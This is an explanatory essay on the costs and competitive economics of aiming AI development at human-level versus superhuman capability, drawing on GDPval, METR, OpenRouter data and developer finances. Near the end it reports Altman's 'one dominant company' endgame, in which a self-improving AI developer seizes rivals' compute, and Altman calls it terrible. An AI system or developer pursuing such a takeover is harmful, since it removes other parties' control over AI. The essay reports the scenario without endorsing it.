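Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains more of the recent progress than better algorithms do, and its strongest evidence is the use of training data written by other models, known as distillation. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found rapid gains, so distillation can't be the whole explanation. To the extent that distillation does explain the progress, training human-level AI takes less compute over time partly because other developers keep building models that exceed human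 level.

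## What AI work costs compared with human work

People who buy AI work pay for each use, not directly for the training run. They usually also pay someone to check the result and redo it when it is wrong. The charge for using the model is often the smallest of these costs.

### Cost per successful task

If a buyer repeats a task until an attempt succeeds, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the buyer needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Someone has to check each of them, so

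cost per successful task = (price per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes a similar measure that leaves out checking, and compares it with what a human expert would charge for the same problem. If no model ever solves the problem, the cost of using AI is infinite, however low the price per attempt, and the buyer should hire the expert.

Suppose a software company wants to fix bugs. A weak model charges $1 per attempt and fixes 25% of them, while a strong model charges $10 and fixes 80%. A senior engineer has to read every proposed fix, which costs $30 each time. The costs per fixed bug are then

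weak model: ($1 + $30) ÷ 0.25 = $124

strong model: ($10 + $30) ÷ 0.8 = $50

The strong model costs ten times as much per attempt but less than half as much per fixed bug, because the engineer reads an average of 1.25 attempted fixes for each fixed bug instead of four.

If the company has automatic tests that catch every bad fix for 10 cents per check, the weak model costs $4.40 per fixed bug and the strong one costs $12.63. The company should then use the weak model, even though it fails three times out of four. With these two models, the strong one is cheaper only if a check costs more than about $3.

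The weak model is also cheaper when the work is easy. If both models correct 98% of spelling mistakes and the engineer still reads every correction, the weak model costs about $32 and the strong one about $41.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent. Since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, the company would probably ask a person to fix the bug after a few failures.

### OpenAI's comparison with professionals

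Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated these costs for office work. OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their jobs. A task might require a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. Experts from the same occupation then compared unlabelled work by a model and a professional. Some may have guessed which was the model's, since OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

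On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, a professional took 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost 76 cents, which is 474 times cheaper before counting the cost of checking its work. An expert needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to check the result.

Patwardhan and colleagues considered two ways to use a model. In one, a professional tries the model once and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough, which costs

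price per attempt + cost of checking + (1 − success rate) × cost of a professional

In the other, the professional keeps trying the model until it succeeds. The table converts the paper's results into dollars per task. A professional working alone costs $361.

| Model | Success rate | Price per attempt | One attempt, then a professional | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | $689 |
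| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $297 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $222 |

GPT-4o costs seven cents per attempt, but using it still loses money because a professional spends nearly two hours checking each attempt, and most are not good enough. Trying a model once saves money only if it succeeds more than about 24% of the time, which is the cost of checking its work divided by the cost of having a professional do the task. GPT-5 costs eleven times as much as GPT-4o per attempt but a third as much per successful task. If GPT-5 were free, the $222 in the last column would fall by only about $2.

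Success here means that graders preferred the model's work to an experienced professional's, but many buyers would accept lower quality. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its work on them as bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest was usable. A buyer who accepts any usable work would therefore get it on roughly 82% of attempts, at about $106 per task.

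That buyer also has to consider the worst mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's failures, or nearly 2% of all tasks, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If each of these cost $20,000 and nobody caught them, they would add about $370 to the average task, more than the professional's entire fee. Patwardhan and colleagues leave this cost out. They also leave out mistakes by the human professionals and the time managers spend checking human work. Counting those would make AI look better.

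OpenAI's models have since improved a lot on this test. The company reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, and in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 did so in 83%. If checking still takes 109 minutes, an 83% success rate puts the cost per successful task at about $104. Even a perfect model couldn't lower that below $86, so any further saving has to come from checking faster or checking less.

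The tasks are also more clearly specified than most work. Each came with all the information needed to do it, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the instructions and left it to work out the context. If a company has to spend an hour explaining each task, the wages for that hour are part of the task's cost.

### Longer tasks

Longer tasks give an AI agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. Suppose a weak agent has a 50% chance of getting through each hour's worth of human work. It then completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. It costs $4 for each hour's worth of work it attempts. A stronger agent costs $12 for each hour's worth but has a 50% chance of getting through two hours' worth. A person costs $120 an hour and always succeeds. If noticing a failure costs nothing, the costs per successful task are as follows.

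| Time a person needs | Person | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | $8 | $17 |
| 2 hours | $240 | $32 | $48 |
| 4 hours | $480 | $256 | $192 |
| 8 hours | $960 | $8,192 | $1,536 |

The weak agent is cheapest for tasks of up to two hours, the strong agent for four-hour tasks and the person for eight-hour tasks. The person's cost doubles when the task's length doubles, while the agents' costs rise much faster.

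Dividing the work can change the answer. If someone can split the eight-hour task into eight pieces and check each one before the next begins, the weak agent costs $64 plus the cost of the checks. Real agents may also be less likely to fail after getting through the first few hours, in which case their costs would rise more slowly than in the table.

METR measures a task's length by how long human experts take to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR would expect the model to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may take less than two hours on a two-hour task, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

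These horizons have grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether developers were achieving this growth partly by spending more and more on each task. If so, the longest horizons might show what is possible without being practical for everyday work.

Ord used a METR chart that shows how each agent's time horizon grows with its budget, and divided the budget by the horizon to get an hourly cost. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour, whatever the length of the task. Grok 4 costs 40 cents an hour at its cheapest and $13 near its limit. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 costs $40 an hour at its cheapest. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time, it costs $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as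 the engineer.

Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially from one leading model to the next. He warns against relying much on the comparison with human wages, because the chart covered only a few models and METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the prices of an older, more expensive one.

Dividing the spending limit by the horizon also overstates the cost of a typical task at that horizon, because the limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks the agent completes, which cost much more. GPT-5 needs a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but in METR's public data its successful attempts at tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29. For recent leading models, successful attempts at tasks near each model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that percentage hasn't risen as horizons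 have grown.

The 3% figure probably understates what a buyer would pay, because it leaves out failed attempts and agents tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks. But even a figure several times higher would be far below a human wage. Ord's figures are better evidence that the last gains in performance are expensive than that ordinary agent work is expensive.

### Where agents stop being cheaper

*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a pattern that fits both sets of figures, in which agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. A company that keeps increasing its spending on agents therefore solves many problems cheaply and then suddenly stops making progress.

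An agent's "expenditure horizon", a term from METR (2026), is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. METR measured it in AI research using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors told METR that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,400 of labour.

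METR started six runs with different models from a record training time of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were due to chance variation in training times and vanished when METR retested their programs, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, so a laboratory with $1,000 to spend on this problem might do better with one of the newer agents, while one with $50,000 should mostly hire people.

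A laboratory can't get $50,000 worth of progress by running a good $1,000 agent fifty times. METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent that reaches only the low branches can strip them quickly and cheaply, but a second agent of the same height will find nothing left to pick.

METR's set-up probably made the agents look more expensive than they need to be, since experiments on rented chips accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would cut the cost but not improve the best result much. It also tested agents working alone, and a person who uses an agent for the easy improvements may do better than an agent or a person working alone.

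A cheaper model with the same abilities can do the easier work for less money, but harder work requires a more capable model. METR expects agents to eventually be more cost-effective than people at every budget. The cost curves for agents and people will then never cross, so there will be no expenditure horizon.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Reaching a new level of performance can be extremely expensive at first. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for most people but had long been hard for AI systems. The model used an average of 57 million tokens per puzzle across 100 puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, later estimated the cost at about $4,500 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle it had paid people.

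A year later, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, nearly 400 times cheaper than o3 but still more than twice the human price. A cheaper version of GPT-5.2 scored a few points lower, at about o3's level, for about a dollar per puzzle, which is less than a person costs.

Prices for most other tasks have probably fallen more slowly than for ARC-AGI, a famous test that developers had strong incentives to work on. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the amount varied by task. Newer models often use more tokens per task, in which case the price of completing a task falls less than the price per token.

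A fall of exactly tenfold in two years would halve the price about every seven months. If wages don't change, the time until AI becomes cheaper than a person is then

months = 24 × log₁₀(cost of AI ÷ cost of a person)

An AI system that costs four times as much as a person would become cheaper than the person in a little over 14 months. If its price fell as fast as the ARC-AGI price did, that would take less than three months. The formula applies only to the part of the cost that falls. It works for puzzles with known answers, but not for an office report that someone must spend two hours checking, because the cost of that person's time doesn't fall with the price of AI.

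People with access to the best models are spending much more. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, four times as much as in mid-August. Emberson finds a similar growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 a day.

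Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, although OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, which suggests a price of roughly $50 per hour of agent time. This figure is approximate because it combines a median with an average. Not all of those hours were useful, since agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

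OpenAI's researchers still seem to value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months.

Cunningham shows why spending is a poor guide to value. Suppose a company chooses its spending E to make V − E as large as possible, where V is the value it gets from the agents. It stops when another dollar of spending adds only a dollar of value. If 1% more spending adds *e*% more value at that point, then

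E ÷ V = e

If *e* is 0.5, the company spends 50 cents for every dollar of value. It spends 10 cents if *e* is 0.1, which happens when agents do the easy work cheaply and more spending barely helps. When the returns from extra agents fall faster, each dollar spent on agents produces more value on average, so their share of a laboratory's budget understates their share of its results.

GitHub used AI agents to rewrite the software that runs Copilot, its coding assistant, in the programming language Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). AI use cost about $120,000, or about 15 cents a line.

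*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists the migration of GitHub's Copilot runtime to Rust alongside recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that AI has changed the economics of software engineering. If the migration would have taken five engineers 18 months without agents, at $200,000 a year each, it would have cost $1.5 million. The AI bill of $120,000 is 8% of that, but it doesn't include the salaries of the people who directed the agents and reviewed the changes. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000, and contrasts the "hype" with the reality.

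Rewrites are also unusually easy to check, because the new program has to behave like the old one. When the makers of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, rewrote it in Rust, the existing tests worked on the new version. The programmer Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor, since agents could use the tests to check much of their own work. A company that wants something new has no old program to compare it with, so it will spend more of its budget on people.

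### Which target is cheaper to run

Once a human-level AI system is good enough to use, a superhuman one can save a buyer money mainly by reducing the time spent checking work and correcting mistakes. Suppose a human-level system costs $1 per task and gets 10% of tasks wrong, while a superhuman one costs $10 and gets 1% wrong. Suppose also that checking a result costs $86, as in OpenAI's study. If the buyer checks everything and reruns the failed tasks, both systems cost about $97 per successful task, so the superhuman system's greater accuracy just offsets its higher price.

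A buyer who doesn't check pays

price per task + error rate × cost of an error

The table gives the cheaper option for each system, with or without checking, and assumes that checking catches every error.

| Cost of an error | Human-level system | Superhuman system |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $6, unchecked | $10.50, unchecked |
| $500 | $51, unchecked | $15, unchecked |
| $5,000 | $97, checked | $60, unchecked |
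| $50,000 | $97, checked | $97, checked |

The human-level system is cheaper when mistakes don't matter much, as in sorting email or writing a first draft that someone will rewrite. The superhuman system is cheaper when mistakes are expensive, but not so expensive that someone has to check everything. When someone does have to check everything, the two cost about the same, unless the superhuman system's work is unfamiliar and takes longer to check. If checking took twice as long, the superhuman system's cost would rise to $184.

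When work can be checked automatically, the human-level system has the advantage as long as it can sometimes do the task, because the buyer can afford to discard its failures. Its low price doesn't matter if it can't do the task at all, as with most of the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026.

Without checking, the two systems in the table cost the same when an error costs

(difference in price) ÷ (difference in error rate) = $9 ÷ 0.09 = $100

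If both prices fall tenfold over two years, to 10 cents and $1, while the error rates stay the same, the break-even point falls to $10. For a task where an error costs $50, the human-level system then costs $5.10, including expected errors, and the superhuman one costs $1.50. This reverses the order in the table because the price difference has shrunk to 90 cents while the cost of an error hasn't changed.

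A human-level system may therefore stay cheaper than a particular superhuman one for only a year or two, except on tasks where mistakes cost almost nothing. Its price advantage over human workers should last much longer, since wages are unlikely to fall as fast as AI prices. By the time today's best model is cheap, though, developers will probably be selling a better one at a high price, and buyers will have to decide again which tasks justify paying more.

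## How competition between developers shapes the target

A developer that stops at human level saves compute, but a rival may overtake it or sell the same work for less. A developer that goes further may earn a premium for a few months, then have to spend again to keep it. Two economic models from 2026 describe parts of this choice, but neither marks human level on its capability scale. They can therefore explain why a developer might aim higher or hold back, but not how its system would compare with an accountant or a surgeon.

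### When the frontier is worth the compute

Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, study how AI development affects electricity use. Their developer chooses a capability level *x*, from 0 (build nothing) to 1 (the best that current methods can achieve). It can use a limited amount of cheap renewable power and as much expensive fossil power as it wants. If all electricity cost the same, its profit would be

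profit = θx^λ − Cx^(1+α)

θ is the price buyers would pay for a system at the frontier, and C is the cost of the compute that system needs. The exponent λ describes how steeply the price rises with capability, and the exponent 1 + α describes how steeply the compute needed rises.

Suppose θ is $10 billion, C is $8 billion and 1 + α is 2, so that a system with half the capability needs a quarter of the compute. The table shows the results, in billions of dollars, for two values of λ.

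| Capability | Cost of compute | Profit if λ = 3 | Profit if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | −0.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.625 | 3.13 | −0.68 | 3.13 |
| 0.8 | 5.12 | 0 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When λ is 3, buyers pay little for a mediocre system and a lot for the best one, so the developer makes money only at capability levels near the frontier. When λ is 1, the last improvements cost more than buyers will pay for them, so the developer earns the most at a level of 0.625.

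The dividing line is λ = 1 + α. At or above it, doubling the compute at least doubles what buyers will pay, and the developer either goes to the frontier or builds nothing. Below it, the most profitable level is

x = [θλ ÷ ((1 + α)C)]^(1/(1 + α − λ))

or the frontier, if this comes out above 1.

A high λ is not enough by itself to make the frontier profitable. If buyers in the example would pay only $7 billion for the frontier system, the developer would lose money at every capability level, even with λ at 3. Limited renewable power can also keep the developer at an intermediate level, if it is worth using up the cheap electricity but not buying more. A large enough market can lead the developer to the frontier even when λ is low. With λ at 1, the market would have to be worth at least $16 billion.

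Gui and Dai estimated the exponents from data on AI investment, electricity use and scores on a test that combines images and text. In their scenario for the United States, doubling the compute multiplies what buyers will pay by about 2.6, so the developer goes to the frontier. The figure is about 2.5 for China and 1.7 for the European Union, where the developer stops at 0.585. If the European market were as large as the American one, its developer would go to the frontier too.

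These numbers are illustrative, since the estimates of λ rest on three annual figures per region. Gui and Dai don't consider any region's classification statistically firm, although the American one held up under other methods. They also used investment to estimate what buyers would pay, and investors can misjudge buyers for a long time.

In Gui and Dai's model, adding a second developer can lower the capability level a developer aims for, because the two share the market and each earns less from an improvement. With the American numbers, both still aim for the frontier once the market exceeds about $170 billion. In a medium-sized market, at least one of them may settle for renewable power, which limits how far it can scale.

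But this economic model covers only a single period, so it leaves out what a developer would lose later by settling for a less capable system now. In the real market, some of its customers would start to leave within weeks.

### Taking customers and creating value

When a developer improves its model, some of the new customers come from rivals, so part of the developer's gain is profit that rivals lose. Many users also pay less than the model is worth to them, so the developer doesn't capture the full benefit of the improvement. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compare the two effects. Developers invest too much in capability from society's point of view if an improvement takes more profit from rivals than it gives users in benefits they don't pay for, and too little if it takes less.

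The comparison comes down to

profit taken from rivals ÷ benefit left to users = price sensitivity × profit margin × rivals' market share

Price sensitivity is roughly the percentage of usage a model loses when its price rises by 1%. If price sensitivity is high, buyers wouldn't pay much more for a better model, so an improvement benefits them less. A high margin makes each customer taken from a rival more profitable.

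If developers set the prices that maximise their profit, price sensitivity and margin cancel out:

ratio = (1 − s₀ − s) ÷ (1 − s)

If three developers each hold 27% of the market, the other 19% goes to alternatives outside the race, such as an open-weight model that hosting companies sell at cost. When one developer improves its model, it takes $74 of profit from rivals for every $100 of benefit it leaves to users. This ratio is the rivals' combined share, 54%, divided by the 73% of the market that the developer doesn't hold. Because users gain more than rivals lose, the developer invests too little. A small improvement is worth 17% more to everyone combined, including the developer, than to the developer alone.

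This ratio can't exceed 1, because a developer loses no profit when customers leave a model it sells at cost. Developers would invest too much only if their margins were higher than the formula assumes. At a margin of 80%, price sensitivity would have to be above 2.3 for that to happen, and Zhang and colleagues report estimates from 0.69 to about 2. The lowest estimate can't be right if developers set prices to maximize profit, because with a sensitivity below 1 they could always earn more by raising prices.

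"Everybody" here means only developers and their customers, so the calculation leaves out accidents, misuse and other harm to third parties. If the harm from a small improvement exceeded 17% of what the improvement is worth to its developer, the conclusion would be that developers invest too much, not too little. Many people who worry about superhuman AI expect far more harm than that, so the result is unlikely to settle their argument with the developers.

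### What buyers pay for the best model

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues studied 358 model versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models by editing one line of code. In a typical week between February 2024 and October 2026, the ten largest versions earned 88% of the revenue. At equal prices, a model one standard deviation more capable than another gets about 15 times as much use.

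The advantage depends heavily on what people use the model for.

| Use | Share of all use | Effect of one standard deviation more capability | Time for a leading version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 21 times the use | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 8 times | 14 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 9 times | 29 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 5 times | 22 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | 6 times | No measurable loss |
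| Trivia | 0.1% | 1.7 times | 37 weeks |

The multiples come from data up to May 2025. Over the whole period they are smaller, about 7 for programming and 1 for trivia, partly because the later data are less complete. It makes sense that programming has the higher multiple, since one bad change by a coding agent can ruin hours of work and many models can answer simple trivia questions.

Programming makes up half of the use on OpenRouter, so a developer that wants this market has a strong reason to go beyond human level at programming, even if its translation customers would never notice. But OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly, and they don't appear in the data.

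Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed to about 47%, from 144% the quarter before.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If so, customers care who is ahead. But revenue still grew by nearly half in three months, so a developer can fall a little behind and survive. The revenue figure also combines sales of Anthropic's best model with sales of its cheaper ones, so it is weaker evidence than OpenRouter's data that customers pay a premium for the very best model.

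Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, about 3% of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which has almost no bearing on whether selling AI is profitable.

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports estimated compute payments of $150 billion to $175 billion outside that total.

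At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns $68 billion a year, and the first year's commitments alone would take all of it. The company is betting on a much larger market. That growth could come from using the same chips to serve cheaper models to more people, rather than from charging a premium for superhuman work.

### Good enough, for much less

Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it tests, with a score of 65 on its index. But in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5, a tier below its top models, for most coding and knowledge tasks.

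Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 and its low-cost Muse Ember at 36, but Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task. With a price sensitivity of 0.69, a fiftyfold lower price would attract about 15 times as much use, the same increase as from one standard deviation of extra capability. Revenue would still fall by 70%, because each customer would pay so much less. Price sensitivity should be above 1, though, and in that case the cheap model would bring in more revenue than the expensive one.

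Many companies choose AI models that are good enough for their needs over the most capable ones. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models worked well and were cheap and easy to customise, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

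In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". He thinks some open models are just as good.

A developer can serve more than one kind of customer. Suppose ten customers have hard problems and would each pay $20 for an answer from the best model or $2 for one from a cheap model. Another ninety have routine problems and would each pay $3 for the best model's answer or $2.50 for the cheap model's. Each answer costs the developer $2 to produce with the best model and 10 cents with the cheap one.

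| What the developer sells | Customers | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at $3 | 100 | $100 |
| Best model at $20 | 10 | $180 |
| Cheap model at $2.50 | 90 | $216 |
| Both, at $20 and $2.50 | 100 | $396 |

A developer that can sell only one model earns more from the cheap one than from its best one. It earns much more by selling both, which is presumably why Anthropic and Meta sell several tiers. A developer can therefore pursue a superhuman target even when demand for human-level work is strong, and revenue from that work may help pay for it.

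### How open-weight followers push leaders up

Suppose, in the same example, that an open-weight model catches up with the cheap tier, and firms that host it offer routine answers for 15 cents each. These firms didn't train the model, so they have no training cost to recover. A closed rival has to recover the cost of training its own model, so it may not want to cut its price to the running cost.

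The developer has to match that price, and its profit on routine problems drops from $216 to $4.50. Customers with hard problems now have a better cheap option too, so the most they will pay for the best model falls from $20 to $18.15. The developer still earns $161.50 from them. Before the open-weight model arrived, routine work brought in more than half of the profit. Now 97% comes from problems that the open-weight model can't solve, and the next dollar of research should go toward those problems.

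Prices on OpenRouter are consistent with this account. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year, mainly because developers release better and cheaper models. Developers rarely cut the prices of models already on sale.

At the rate Zhang and colleagues calculated, a developer that stopped releasing new models while its rivals continued would have only about 13% of its original market share after a year. If all the leading developers stopped together, each would still lose about 41% of its share in a year to outside alternatives. An agreement among the leaders to stay at human level would slow the loss of customers but not end it.

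The 41% figure is probably too high because it is based on outsiders continuing to improve at the frontier's old pace. Open-weight developers that learn from the leaders' outputs would have less to learn from. The outside group is also a rough stand-in for open-weight AI, because it includes free services and many small models but excludes major open-weight models with benchmark scores, which are counted among the rivals.

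Distillation makes the human-level target even less attractive, because a company that already has a more capable model can use it to produce a cheap human-level one at little extra cost. A company that aims only for human level therefore competes with its more ambitious rivals' distilled models as well as with models that are free to download.

A developer could protect itself by being hard to replace. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, estimates that a developer loses half of a benchmark lead within six to twelve months, but argues that the cost of switching lasts longer. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which companies have built into their software testing and compliance systems. PitchBook credits it with 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies.

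A developer with customers like these can keep charging for work that an open-weight model does equally well, so it would have good reason to spend its next billion dollars on integration and support instead of capability. But this strategy works best for developers that already have such customers, and Anthropic attracted many of its customers with strong models.

### A lead that lasts months

Even a successful leader may struggle to earn back its costs. On OpenRouter, the median frontier model version loses half of its share of revenue within about twelve weeks of its first month on sale, and has about 4% of that share left a year later. The older model still works as well as it did at launch, but customers switch to better ones, and newer models from rivals take about four-fifths of the lost share.

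Zhang and colleagues turn this into a payback rule. They take a version's revenue a month after launch and express it as a yearly rate. If the market grows as fast as the leading developers' revenue, the version's total revenue, discounted at 10% a year, is only 0.53 to 0.65 times that rate. To repay its development cost, it therefore needs

yearly revenue rate after one month = cost ÷ (profit margin × 0.53 to 0.65)

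A version that costs $1 billion and has a 60% margin needs to be earning $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion a year by the end of its first month. If the market didn't grow, it would need $4.2 billion.

A model that cost $1 billion to train would need to earn $3 billion. That is less than 5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third quarter's pace, so the training run looks affordable. If the next run cost $10 billion, the new model would need to earn about two-fifths of what the whole company earns now. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that in 2025, neither of the two closed-model developers with reported finances earned enough, after paying for inference, to cover the value its models lost that year. OpenAI did so only if its spending on users who don't pay is excluded.

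Following other developers looks attractive because the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls faster than the price a developer can charge for it. At Epoch AI's central estimate of the rate of progress, a developer that waits six months needs about a third as much training compute for the same performance. Over the same six months, the price of that performance on OpenRouter falls by about 46%. The follower misses the early customers, but it also avoids paying for the leader's failed experiments.

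The case for leading depends on what carries over from one model to the next. Much of a training programme produces data, methods and infrastructure that the developer can reuse. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year, while a single version loses 96% of its revenue share in a year. They also find that the extra revenue from a successful release tends to persist through the developer's later versions. A frontier model may be a poor investment on its own, but a company that skips one may find the next one harder to build.

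That argument has a limit, since a developer must keep spending to maintain a lead that halves every year or so. The argument is strongest for a developer that expects one of its future models to be worth far more than today's. Without that expectation, a developer could lose money on each model while hoping that the next will recover the losses.

### Investors, staff and governments

Besides sales, the need to raise money gives developers a reason to aim high. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, places this between SpaceX's share offering in June and OpenAI's, which Parekh expects in 2027. A company that wants investors to finance hundreds of billions of dollars of computing has to describe a very large future market, which is difficult if it promises only to do today's office work at falling prices.

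Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If investors accept that warning, they will expect Anthropic to build models good enough for frontier research, even if its ordinary customers don't need models that capable.

Investors won't be able to dictate the target, however. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. An independent trust can elect most of the board, and the law requires Anthropic to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The founders could choose a lower target without other shareholders outvoting them, but they might find it harder to raise the money for their existing commitments.

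Competition for staff can push a company toward a more ambitious target or away from one. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems will prefer a company that builds them, and employees who own shares gain when investors expect rapid growth. But a company can lose people if it appears reckless. 龙 reports in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* that some OpenAI employees privately doubted the company's commitment to safety after it dismissed three people who worked on safety. OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information with outside organisations.

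Governments add national rivalry to the competition between developers. The House chairs called the use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. They want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

These two recommendations would affect the target differently. A ban would protect American developers from some of their cheapest competitors, so they could earn more from human-level work. Good American open models would restore the price pressure. Neither requires superintelligence, since the chairs' complaint is about models that are cheap and good enough.

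Developers disagree about how to respond. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the issue, because its main customers are businesses, which are the customers most likely to switch to a cheaper model.

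### The fear of a single winner

A developer may also aim for superhuman AI because it fears what a rival would do with it. Altman discussed this possibility with OpenAI's staff in October 2026, as The Information first reported on 19 October in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The article describes the "endgames", a term from its headline, as proposals that the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. Altman didn't present them as forecasts or as OpenAI's official strategy.

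1. **An international regulator.** A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect developers and enforce safety standards. Altman prefers this option, and suggested something similar in 2023.
2. **A merger of the main laboratories.** The leading developers would combine, or pool their results, in an organisation like the physics laboratory CERN, which would supply new models to the participating countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis.
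3. **One dominant company.** The first developer whose AI can improve itself would use its economic power to take computing away from everyone else, or "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes Altman as saying of the third endgame, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." According to 龙, Altman included it only for completeness, but some employees took it as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of Anthropic's central figures. Altman also told employees that OpenAI has to decide within a year which option to promote.

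Both the regulator and the merger require companies or governments to coordinate. Until they do, Altman said, OpenAI can't give up ground to its competitors. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) points out the contradiction that companies are discussing how to limit their speed but none wants to slow down first.

Whether competing developers can both stop at human level depends on what each wants most. Suppose a developer rates the possible outcomes from 0 to 10. It gives an 8 if both it and its rival stop at human level, a 3 if both continue, and a 0 if only the rival continues, because the rival may end up controlling everything.

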